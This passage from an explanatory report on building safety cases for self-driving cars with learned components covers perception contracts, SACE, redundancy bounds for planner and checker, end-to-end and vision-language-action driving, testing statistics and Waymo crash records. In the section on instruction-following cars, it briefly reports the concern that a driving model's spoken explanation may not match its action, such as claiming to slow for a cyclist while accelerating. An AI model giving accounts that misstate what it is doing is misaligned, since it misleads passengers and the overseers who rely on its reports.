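Herd and colleagues intend the situation-specific contracts in CUBICS to let a guarantee from perception serve as evidence for an assumption in planning. They have tried the contracts only on single components and leave composing several of them to future work. They argue against building one statistical model of the whole vehicle, because it would be fragile and nobody has complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Current safety cases in industry combine figures for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest,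 but this description doesn't explain how a reviewer should combine a figure such as "99.7% of encounters" with an argument such as "experienced engineers reviewed the planner".

The maker could also lose important information by passing on only one overall figure for each component. In rain, the camera-based detector misses more people and the car takes longer to stop. If the braking team sees only the detector's average over all weather, it can't tell that both problems occur together. The teams would need to exchange separate guarantees for each situation on a shared list.

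For some tasks, engineers can replace part of the calculation with a proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with "perception contracts". A contract must cover everything the perception module might output, at least in some part of the environment, and the vehicle must remain safe under any output the contract permits. Engineers can use such contracts to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

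Suppose the example car has 0.6 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and its contract limits the error in the measured position to 0.3 metres. If the controller keeps the measured position within 0.2 metres of the centre, the true position is within 0.5 metres, and the car stays in its lane. The proof doesn't require analysing any images, but the maker still needs tests to show that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres. The method is also harder to apply to pedestrians, because a person the detector misses has no measured position and so no error to limit.

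*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for stronger theories of how uncertainty passes from one component to the next, and of what engineers must recheck after an update. Until these exist, contracts are most useful for finding mismatched assumptions, and the final number for the vehicle still depends on judgement.

### SACE: working down from the vehicle

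Contracts connect neighbouring parts, but the maker also has to show that the list of promises is the right one. In the SACE method from the University of York, Hawkins and colleagues start with the vehicle and work down. Developers list the hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the vehicle has to behave to keep the risk from them acceptable. They then divide the design into smaller and smaller parts, and at each level, or tier, they derive requirements for the parts from the requirements above. In the example car, this might give:

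| Tier | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 0: Car | On wet nights, stop for every visible pedestrian in the car's path, with at most 5 failures in 100,000 encounters |
| 1: Subsystems | Perception reports the pedestrian at 25 m; planning requests braking in time; the brakes achieve 4 m/s² |
| 2: Components | The camera detector fails in at most 3 of 1,000 encounters; the radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses |

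At each tier, the developers have to show that the design fulfils every requirement. They can support this with tests or proofs at that tier, with the argument for the tier below, or with both. They also have to explain why the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues do not accept a bare statement that two requirements are related.

The case for a learned component joins the wider safety case where a requirement is assigned to that component. Developers can then follow AMLAS, which takes the requirement of 3 failures in 1,000 as given, so they have to justify that number in the SACE argument above it. Test results then feed back into the wider case, first from the component, then from the subsystem and finally from the whole car.

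Requirements also change during development. Hawkins and colleagues describe a bought-in part, such as a sensor, that turns out not to meet its requirement, so the developers have to change the design and reallocate the requirements. If the best available detector fails in 5 of 1,000 encounters, the example car can still meet its perception limit only if the radar misses no more than 6 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses.

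SACE also addresses the A340 problem directly. A design that meets every requirement may still do something else that is dangerous, so at each tier developers look for hazardous failures that the design itself makes possible. They can use a list of guidewords, including "less" (the system detects fewer objects than there are), "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". For the example car, "intermittent" could lead them to consider a detector that finds a pedestrian only in every other frame. If the tracker waits for three detections in a row, the planner would never receive the pedestrian's position.

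The developers can respond by changing the design, adding a requirement or restricting how the car operates. If they change the design, they have to repeat the analysis, because the change may introduce a new failure.

This is a good way to find gaps, and it gives the detector's test report a clear place in the argument. But SACE has no formula for combining the evidence, and it covers only the work before the vehicle enters service.

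### Why a measured failure rate is only a proxy

The argument from the vehicle down to the detector ends in a measured failure rate. Burton's causal model helps explain why such a rate is less certain than it looks. In this model, a failure starts with a cause, such as a training set with few umbrellas. The cause leaves the network with an insufficiency, such as poor recognition of people under umbrellas. When such a person appears, the network makes an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if the rest of the perception system doesn't compensate for it.

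A test measures the outcome for a sample of inputs. Burton's measured failure rate is the share of tested inputs on which the component breaks its promise, so it treats all of them as equally likely. On the road, some are far more common than others, and nobody can fully describe how often each occurs in something as complex as city traffic. The measured rate is therefore only a proxy for the real one. A lower target also demands a more exact estimate. Burton concludes that direct measurement will usually not be enough and combines it with three other kinds of evidence:

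| Kind of evidence | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Failures in a representative set of encounters |
| Tests for particular insufficiencies | Whether misses come in a row, or whether slight noise in the image causes them |
| Measures during operation | The share of missed pedestrians that the radar catches |
| Measures during design | More training images of umbrellas, or a smaller ODD |

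Even with all four, the conclusion that the system is safe enough involves what Burton calls a "leap of faith". The evidence can make the leap smaller only if it concerns errors that can lead to a crash and the maker shows that each test measures what it is meant to.

The maker also has to show how well each safety measure works against each class of error, because an average can be misleading. Suppose glare causes 2.7 of the camera detector's 3 failures per 1,000 encounters, and the radar misses only 1 in 1,000 of those pedestrians. The other 0.3 failures involve people standing close to a parked van, and the radar misses one in five of them because their echoes merge with the van's. Both sensors then miss the pedestrian in 6.3 of 100,000 encounters, twice the limit for perception. People next to vans account for only a tenth of the camera's failures but 96% of the cases that both sensors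 miss.

In Burton's own example, also about pedestrian detection, the remedies differ by type of error. Simple plausibility checks can filter out many false detections. For some missed pedestrians, there may be no effective check while the car is driving, so developers have to prevent the misses during training and may accept more false detections in return. The example does not give numbers, such as how many consecutive images the detector may get wrong, so it shows how to organise such an analysis but not whether a real detector would pass.

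Burton expects that for many applications, a convincing safety argument will be possible only if the maker demands less of the system, for example by allowing it to operate in fewer scenarios. The operating envelope then depends partly on the safety argument, and the maker should expect to revise the envelope as evidence becomes available.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

In the example car, the camera and radar back each other up, as do the planner and checker. If each member of a pair fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent.

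Littlewood and Rushby report that careful experiments with software contradict this. Even when separate teams develop two programs, the programs cannot be assumed to fail independently, and one explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For two ordinary channels A and B with failure probabilities p_A and p_B, the probability that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

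where θ is the difficulty of an input for a channel and the covariance measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose 2% of encounters are hard, and each channel misses half of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Assume that the misses are independent within each group. Each channel then has an overall failure rate of 1.1%, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The true rate is 50 in 10,000, about 41 times as high, because nearly all the joint failures happen in the hard encounters.

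Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem for one special design. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required it to fail in at most 1 of 1,000 demands. A second, hard-wired system is much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. The simple system may be "perfect", meaning it will never fail in a way that matters for safety.

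Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is *not* perfect. Then

P(the system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the simple channel is perfect, the system doesn't fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on the demand at hand, so a failure of the complex channel makes no difference to it. This lets Littlewood and Rushby multiply the two probabilities, which isn't possible for two ordinary failure rates.

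The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other.
- The simple channel is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. If a test reveals even one failure, the claim is gone and the developers have to replace the channel.
- Perfection refers to the critical safety properties. A program that perfectly follows a mistaken specification doesn't qualify.
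- The assessors account separately for anything that could defeat both channels.

The last condition is needed partly because nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail may start to doubt whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trust the simple channel less too. In a follow-up paper on two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem of dependent beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby handle it by adding a term C for common causes:

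P(the system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Assessors in the British nuclear industry have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes and should not claim less, however good the design looks.

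### When one error defeats both planner and checker

For a complex channel with a monitor, which is closer to the example car, Littlewood and Rushby give a similar bound:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B,

where F_A is the failure rate of the complex channel, P_B the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the learned planner makes a dangerous proposal 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous proposal gets through at a rate of

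10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that also blinds the checker, for example a pedestrian whom neither of them receives. All of these get through, and the rate becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is 11 times as high. The size of the shared part matters more than the quality of the checker:

| Share of dangerous proposals that also blind the checker | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
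|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a share of 1%, making the checker ten times as good lowers the rate by only 8%, while halving the share lowers the rate by 45%. So once the checker works reasonably well, the maker should focus on separating the checker's inputs from the planner's.

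P_B is the probability that the checker can ever fail, which is different from its miss rate. A checker with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 certainly fails sometimes, and multiplying that rate by the planner's failure rate is justified only if the failures are independent. A P_B of 1 in 1,000 means that the assessors are 99.9% sure the checker never fails. This gives the same product but is a much stronger claim, and it has to be supported by evidence such as a formal proof.

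A checker that applies a proven formula for the safe following distance could come close to meeting that standard, but it gets its distances from sensors, which work better in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore exclude the link between the monitored quantity and the real event from the claim of perfection, and treat it as a matter of reliability. For the example car, the proof can make P_B small, but a missed pedestrian belongs in M.

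A monitor can work exactly as specified and still endanger the vehicle, as one did on an American Airlines flight in 1997. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset a data bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. A checker that brakes hard because a radar echo from a manhole cover looks like an obstacle would make the same kind of mistake, so the safety case also has to include the harm from false interventions.

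The maker can reduce the shared part by giving the checker its own sensor. Hawkins and colleagues warn that redundancy without diversity may not help, because identical components will fail on the same inputs. They suggest using different teams or specifications, but note that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. For learned components, the training data are another likely source of shared failures. Two networks from different companies may both miss people under umbrellas if the companies trained them on the same public images.

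The fraction of dangerous proposals caused by errors that also blind the checker is hard to measure, because dangerous proposals are rare. To show with 95% confidence that this fraction is below 1%, the maker would need about 300 dangerous proposals, with the checker blinded in none of them. Engineers can produce many more cases by deliberately feeding errors into the perception system, but only of the kinds they thought of.

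### When one network does most of the driving

Contracts and tiers both assume that the system has parts with separate tasks. In end-to-end driving, developers train a system as a whole to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into a planned path or steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in this field up to June 2026.

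Developers have good reason to train everything for the final task, because doing so can remove some of the problems of a conventional system. In a conventional system, the perception team may improve a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and the planner may receive simplified data that lacks useful details. The tracker that waits for three detections is an example of the second problem.

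It also removes many of the claims the maker would use to build a safety case. Many modern systems still produce intermediate results that engineers can inspect, such as a map of occupied space or a list of objects, but Guan and colleagues point out that correct intermediate results do not guarantee a safe action. The network may mark a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them, because the path may not depend on that mark. Optimising the whole system together also makes the source of a failure hard to locate.

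If the example car used such a network, the maker could still make claims about the camera, the computer's response time and the brakes. But the network's contract would be something like "inside the ODD, every planned path is safe". That is almost the same as the claim about the whole car, so breaking the argument into parts would not make the hardest part easier.

Guan and colleagues found that most public papers on end-to-end driving report better test results but offer no formal guarantees. Formal verification of these networks is much less advanced than benchmarking. Their survey excludes commercial systems with too little published technical detail, so some companies may have stronger evidence than the literature shows. A regulator can ask companies for that evidence, but an outside reader can't assume it exists.

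A good score in an open-loop test is weak evidence that the car is safe. In such a test, the network plans a path for recorded images, and the score measures how close that path is to the one a human driver took. Because the images are recorded, the network's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, a small error moves the car to a position that may be rare in the training data, where the next error may be larger. Closed-loop simulation is better evidence, provided that the simulated images and road users are realistic enough.

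### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Vision-language-action models take images and written instructions and produce driving actions with an explanation in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for one of these models, SimLingo, which uses a camera to drive in the CARLA simulator.

The study is mainly concerned with passengers giving dangerous instructions, such as telling the car to reverse when someone is behind it. It identifies five functions of the system, including processing the camera images properly and rejecting dangerous instructions. It then examines what could go wrong if each function failed in nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. It also extends the usual hazard analysis to include safe instructions and their expected outcomes, because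 a car that rejects every instruction would never reach its destination.

The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use under stated conditions, such as running in the simulator with a camera as its sensor. The two branches below it contain the claims that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, and each branch divides further by driving situation. Yu and colleagues turned these branches into templates for other systems of the same kind.

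The case is useful because it adds a hazard that older templates omit. But dividing the case by instruction doesn't restore the missing component claims. "Turn left" is safe at an empty junction and dangerous when a cyclist is approaching, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that instruction safety is very dependent on context. The network has to detect the cyclist to reject the instruction. If it doesn't, it will accept the instruction and plan a path into the cyclist's way. Rejecting instructions is therefore not an independent safeguard, because the same perception error can make it fail.

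The maker also cannot rely on the model's explanations to fill the gap. Guan and colleagues warn that an explanation may not reflect how the model chose its path. The model may output "slowing down for the cyclist" while the car is accelerating. Training SimLingo to align language with actions should make such contradictions less likely, but a safety case would need evidence of how often they still occur.

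Yu and colleagues plan to extend their templates to ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting inputs and uncertainty. The claim about processing camera images is a single branch of their published argument. For a real car, that claim would also need most of the evidence that a separate pedestrian detector requires.

### A conventional system beside the network

Some companies run conventional software alongside the network. NVIDIA says that in its DRIVE AV software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end AI system handles the core driving while a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, an NVIDIA announcement by Soares, also describes end-to-end and classical systems running in parallel, in a version meant to support level 4 robotaxis.

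This resembles the planner and checker in the example car, but "in parallel" can mean different things. The conventional system might test the network's path and brake if the path is dangerous. Or it might plan its own path, with a third function choosing between the two. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a news report on a demonstration, describes the second arrangement. It reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's.

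The difference has a large effect on the safety argument. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path 10⁻⁵ times an hour. The conventional planner copes less well with complicated traffic and does so 10⁻³ times an hour. When only one of the two paths is dangerous, the selector picks the wrong one 1% of the time. Even without shared failures, the car then takes a dangerous path at a rate of about

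0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is no better than the network alone. The selector prevents almost all of the network's dangerous paths but lets through about as many from the conventional planner. If the conventional system can only veto a path and brake, its mistakes lead mainly to unnecessary braking. That can also cause crashes, but it is usually less dangerous than driving into someone.

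A selector can still be a good design if it tests both paths against the same safety rules and compares comfort only between paths that pass. Safety then depends mainly on the rules, so the maker should present them as the checker in the safety case.

A reviewer would also want to know what the two systems share. If both use the same cameras, glare may blind them both. According to RoboHorizon, the whole system in the CLA runs on a single chip and uses no lidar. If that is right, a fault in the chip could stop both systems at once, and something else would have to stop the car or alert a driver. Describing them as two systems is not enough to estimate M, the rate of shared failures.

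The frequency of interventions also matters because, as Guan and colleagues note in their survey, a safety filter can hide weaknesses in the planner. A car may have a clean record because its network drives well, or because its conventional safety filter prevents a crash every few hours. In the second car, a filter failure is much more likely to coincide with a network failure. Guan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report what triggers the filter, how often it intervenes, and how its interventions affect progress and comfort. Carmakers should give regulators the same information.

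The main alternative is to keep perception and planning separate, as BMW did in its traffic-jam system with three sensor channels. The maker can then test more claims separately, but it needs more sensors and still has to deal with bad interfaces and failures that the channels share. At the other extreme, a maker could rely on the network alone and treat the whole car as one component. That avoids the problem of combining claims, but the maker then needs enough driving to demonstrate the final injury rate directly.

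For the example car, a learned planner with a separate checker is the most defensible choice if the checker has its own radar and can only slow or stop the car. The maker can then prove that the checker's logic is correct and concentrate its testing on the failures that the planner and checker share.

This design also makes updates easier to justify. If the maker retrains an end-to-end network to recognise umbrellas, the network may also change lanes differently, so earlier tests of its driving no longer apply. The proof of the checker's logic remains valid, because the checker hasn't changed. The maker still has to measure again how often the new network makes dangerous proposals, and in how many of those cases the checker also fails to perceive the hazard.

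## How much testing and road evidence a claim needs

Every failure rate in the safety case has to come from tests or driving, and the maker has to measure many of them again after an update. The amount of driving needed depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each encounter and the encounters are independent. It then gets through n encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the maker needs a failure-free run so long that a detector with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

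(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The maker therefore needs about

n = 3/p

trials without a failure.

The camera detector in the example car is allowed to fail in 3 of 1,000 encounters, and testing that limit takes 1,000 encounters. The whole car is allowed to fail in only 5 of 100,000, which takes 60,000 encounters to test. The car has to brake for a pedestrian once in every 500 hours of wet-night driving, so testing the whole-car limit directly on the road would take 30 million of those hours, which is the practical reason for splitting the claim into parts.

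One failure raises the number of trials the maker needs to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p. If the detector's only failure comes in its 900th encounter, the test has to run to about 1,600 encounters instead of 1,000. The maker should also fix the length of the test in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good gives a bad detector more than a 5% chance of passing.

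*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of this rule. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that automated vehicles do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance required without an injury is under 4 million miles.

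### Failure-free miles and changing software

A large fleet can now drive RAND's 275 million miles in a practical time. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added about 51 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace it would cover the distance in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock's main point still holds, because they asked whether developers could drive that far before releasing the cars, and Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers.

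The rule also assumes that p stays the same throughout the driving. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death but updates the software ten times, so that each of the eleven versions covers 25 million miles. The company can claim that the versions were, on average, no worse than human drivers. But the current version's own 25 million miles support an upper limit of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. The latest version may well be the best so far, but a stronger claim about it has to rest on an argument about what changed.

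Failures may also not be independent. For example, a detector that never recognises people in carnival costumes can still have a clean record from March to December. The miles driven must also have a similar mix of roads, weather and traffic to future driving.

### What fog costs, inside the envelope and outside it

The rarer a condition is, the farther a car must drive to test a claim about it. Suppose the maker of the example car wants to show that the car fails at most once per million kilometres in fog. That takes 3 million failure-free kilometres in fog. If fog makes up 0.5% of driving, the car has to drive 600 million kilometres in total. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need 17 years.

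A shorter test supports only a weak claim about fog. In 3 million kilometres of ordinary driving, the car covers 15,000 kilometres in fog. Even if it never fails in fog, the maker can claim only that it fails less than once per 5,000 kilometres driven in fog.

The maker can reduce the distance needed by testing where fog is common. On a stretch of coast where fog makes up 20% of driving, 15 million kilometres are enough. But the maker then has to show that the fog and the pedestrians on coast roads are similar enough to those in the city.

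Excluding fog from the envelope removes this burden, but the maker then has to prove that the car detects fog. Suppose a car that kept driving in fog would fail once every 1,000 kilometres. To keep failures to one per million kilometres, it can miss at most one fog bank in 1,000, and to show this it has to detect 3,000 fog banks without a miss. If each bank is 2 kilometres long, the car meets one every 400 kilometres, so the maker needs 1.2 million kilometres of driving, one five-hundredth of the distance needed with fog in the envelope.

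This calculation assumes that the car reacts immediately, but the car travels 28 metres while confirming the fog. That is 1.4% of each fog bank, and at one failure per 1,000 kilometres, it is enough to exceed the limit 14 times over. So the car has to detect the fog before reaching it or slow down at the first sign of it. The maker also has to test the stop.

### What each kind of test can support

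Because road driving is so slow, every maker combines it with other evidence.

| Evidence | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | How the car handles situations that someone has listed | How often those situations occur, or what happens in unlisted ones |
| Simulation | Thousands of variations, including some too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator models wrongly, such as glare |
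| Track tests | Braking, timing and sensor range of the real car | Rare combinations, or how real pedestrians behave |
| Silent running | A component's output on many real roads | What would have happened if the component had been in control |
| Crash records | The harm done by the whole vehicle in its present area | Which component was responsible, or how safe the next version is |
| Earlier operation | A starting estimate for a new version or area | How much weight that estimate deserves |

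Scenario tests allow a stricter comparison than crash statistics. Waymo (2023) lists reconstructions of fatal crashes and collision avoidance tests alongside its road data. In the collision avoidance tests, Waymo compared its system with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard. Few people drive like that all the time, so doing well against this model is more impressive than beating the average driver. The result still covers only the conflicts the testers chose.

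Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator's match with reality, which the maker has to measure. For example, the maker could stage 200 runs with a dummy pedestrian on a wet track, repeat them in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the detector responds. If the simulated detector reports pedestrians at 25 metres when the real figure is 22, the simulated car stops in time from 44 km/h, but the real one hits the pedestrian at 17 km/h. A good match on clear days would not show that the simulator models fog correctly. Gyllenhammar and colleagues make the reliability of simulation tools a separate goal in their safety argument, and they list qualifying these tools as remaining work.

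Silent running, known in the industry as shadow mode, is a cheap way to test a detector in rare conditions. The maker installs the new detector in customers' cars, where it processes live images but controls nothing. Software compares its output with the radar, the old detector and the driver's actions, and uploads scenes where the new detector's output differs from them. If 100,000 customers each drive 30 kilometres a day, and 0.5% of that distance is in fog, the detector covers 15,000 kilometres in fog each day and 3 million in 200 days.

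Those kilometres are evidence about the detector, but some of its misses go unrecorded. If both detectors and the radar miss someone on the kerb and the driver has no reason to brake, there is no disagreement, so the scene is not uploaded. To estimate the miss rate, the maker also has to label a random sample of scenes by hand.

Silent running gives much weaker evidence for a planner because it has the same limitation as an open-loop test. If the planner proposes a swerve and the driver goes straight on, the maker never learns what would have happened after the swerve.

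### Counting earlier operation

Starting from zero after every update would throw away most of what the maker knows. Bayesian methods combine earlier knowledge with new data, and in a simple version the maker counts each old kilometre as a fraction w of a new one. If the old version drove m kilometres without a failure and the new one has driven n, the 95% upper limit on the new version's failure rate is

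3 / (wm + n).

With 20 million old kilometres and 1 million new ones, the limit depends mostly on w:

| Weight of an old kilometre | Upper limit on failures per million km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.14 |

The maker has to choose the row based on what changed, because the failure-free kilometres alone don't show which one applies. If the update only altered the passenger display, a weight close to 1 is reasonable. If the maker retrained the detector, it could replay the same recorded scenes through both versions, and should choose a low weight if the new one fails where the old one did not. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines a similar problem that insurers have when a fleet they cover moves into new conditions.

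### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence about driverless cars in service comes from Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways.

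The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figures to account for the 32% of these crashes that people do not report.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
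| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The last row is the least precise, because the percentages imply only three serious crashes where 58 would be expected at the human rate. If the human rate is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The reduction also varies by type of crash. It is 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes.

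*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the same conclusion. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every crash that operators had reported to the federal government and kept those for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes. The rate of these crashes was 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

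Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. So modern safety features in human-driven cars account for little of the gap.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

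The choice of human drivers for comparison has a large effect. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. Weighting is the fairer method if the model behind it is right. Both studies find that Waymo does better than human drivers, but their human crash rates differ so much that the direction of the San Francisco result is more reliable than the exact percentage.

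Injury figures can make driverless cars look safer than their driving is, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but the extra traffic may cancel some of it, and the benefit would disappear if the cars were full.

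Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck someone else. People may read more sceptically than the model, but this result is a reason to distrust findings about who hit whom that rest on descriptions alone. Jang therefore used the contact data for that question, and found about 12 rear-end crashes in which a driverless vehicle struck someone else for every 100 in which someone struck it. The ratio for human drivers is one to one, so Waymo's low rate of running into others probably does not result from how the descriptions are worded.

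The comparison between Waymo and human drivers leaves out some conditions and matches others poorly. Waymo notes that none of its cities gets significant snow. The human mileage is an annual average that does not separate day from night. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so this may count against Waymo if its cars drive more at those hours than human drivers do. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that average as a baseline but add that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe".

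### A component, a new city, a new version

The record supports a strong claim about Waymo's vehicles in the cities where they drive, over the period of the data. Such a claim is hard to support with component tests. The record is much less useful for the other claims in a safety case.

Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 expected at the rate for human drivers. These figures can't establish how often a camera network misses a pedestrian, because other sensors, low speeds and pedestrians who jump out of the way also prevent crashes. A manufacturer that used the same network in a car with fewer sensors could not expect the same result.

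The record doesn't help with wet nights either. Only 2 of the 64 crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened on wet roads, and 26 happened in the dark, but those counts don't give a rate without the miles driven in rain or darkness. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched crashes by conditions and found that vehicles with automation crashed over five times as often as human drivers at dawn and dusk. That sample included vehicles with driver assistance, so the figure doesn't apply to Waymo, but it would be a good reason to test the example detector in low sun.

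Results also differ between cities. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance reported by Collision Repair Mag. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

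Evidence about serious harm builds up slowly in a new city. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles when it reported 86% fewer injury crashes, a significant result, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Over that distance, a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo had none, but a car only as safe as a typical driver would have had a 30% chance of having none too.

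A system with a good crash rate can still be unable to handle some conditions within its operating envelope. A headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not cope with floods. Flooded streets are rare enough that they barely affect the overall crash rate.

Waymo's totals also combine data from every software version it has used. The company describes the figures as retrospective validation and relies on its safety case to decide whether a system is ready.

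### Widening the envelope in stages

Makers can't gather road evidence for a wide envelope before driving in it, so they usually release in stages. The car starts in a narrow envelope that tests and simulation can support, and the maker widens it as evidence comes in.

Waymo's announcements from 2026 show such a sequence, although different cities and vehicles were at different stages:

| Stage | Example |
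|---|---|
| Automated driving with a specialist on board | The Hyundai Ioniq 5, a new vehicle for Waymo, in July |
| No specialist, employees only | Plans for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, in July |
| Riders from a waiting list | Dallas, from February |
| Anyone with the app | Dallas, from August |
| Freeways | Dallas, after separate driverless testing |

Waymo also introduces new hardware in stages. In October, it announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start in three cities before expanding to others. The announcements give the order of the steps but not the results that justified each one. Waymo refers readers to a separate paper for its acceptance criteria. An outsider would want to know what result would have stopped the expansion.

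Precautionary safety is one way to choose the starting point. In the version that Gyllenhammar and colleagues use, the maker first sets an acceptable frequency for each kind of accident and near-accident. The car then restricts its driving so that the predicted frequencies stay below these limits, including for rare events such as an animal running into the road. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that researchers still have to extend the method to every kind of accident and find out whether it scales to a complete car.

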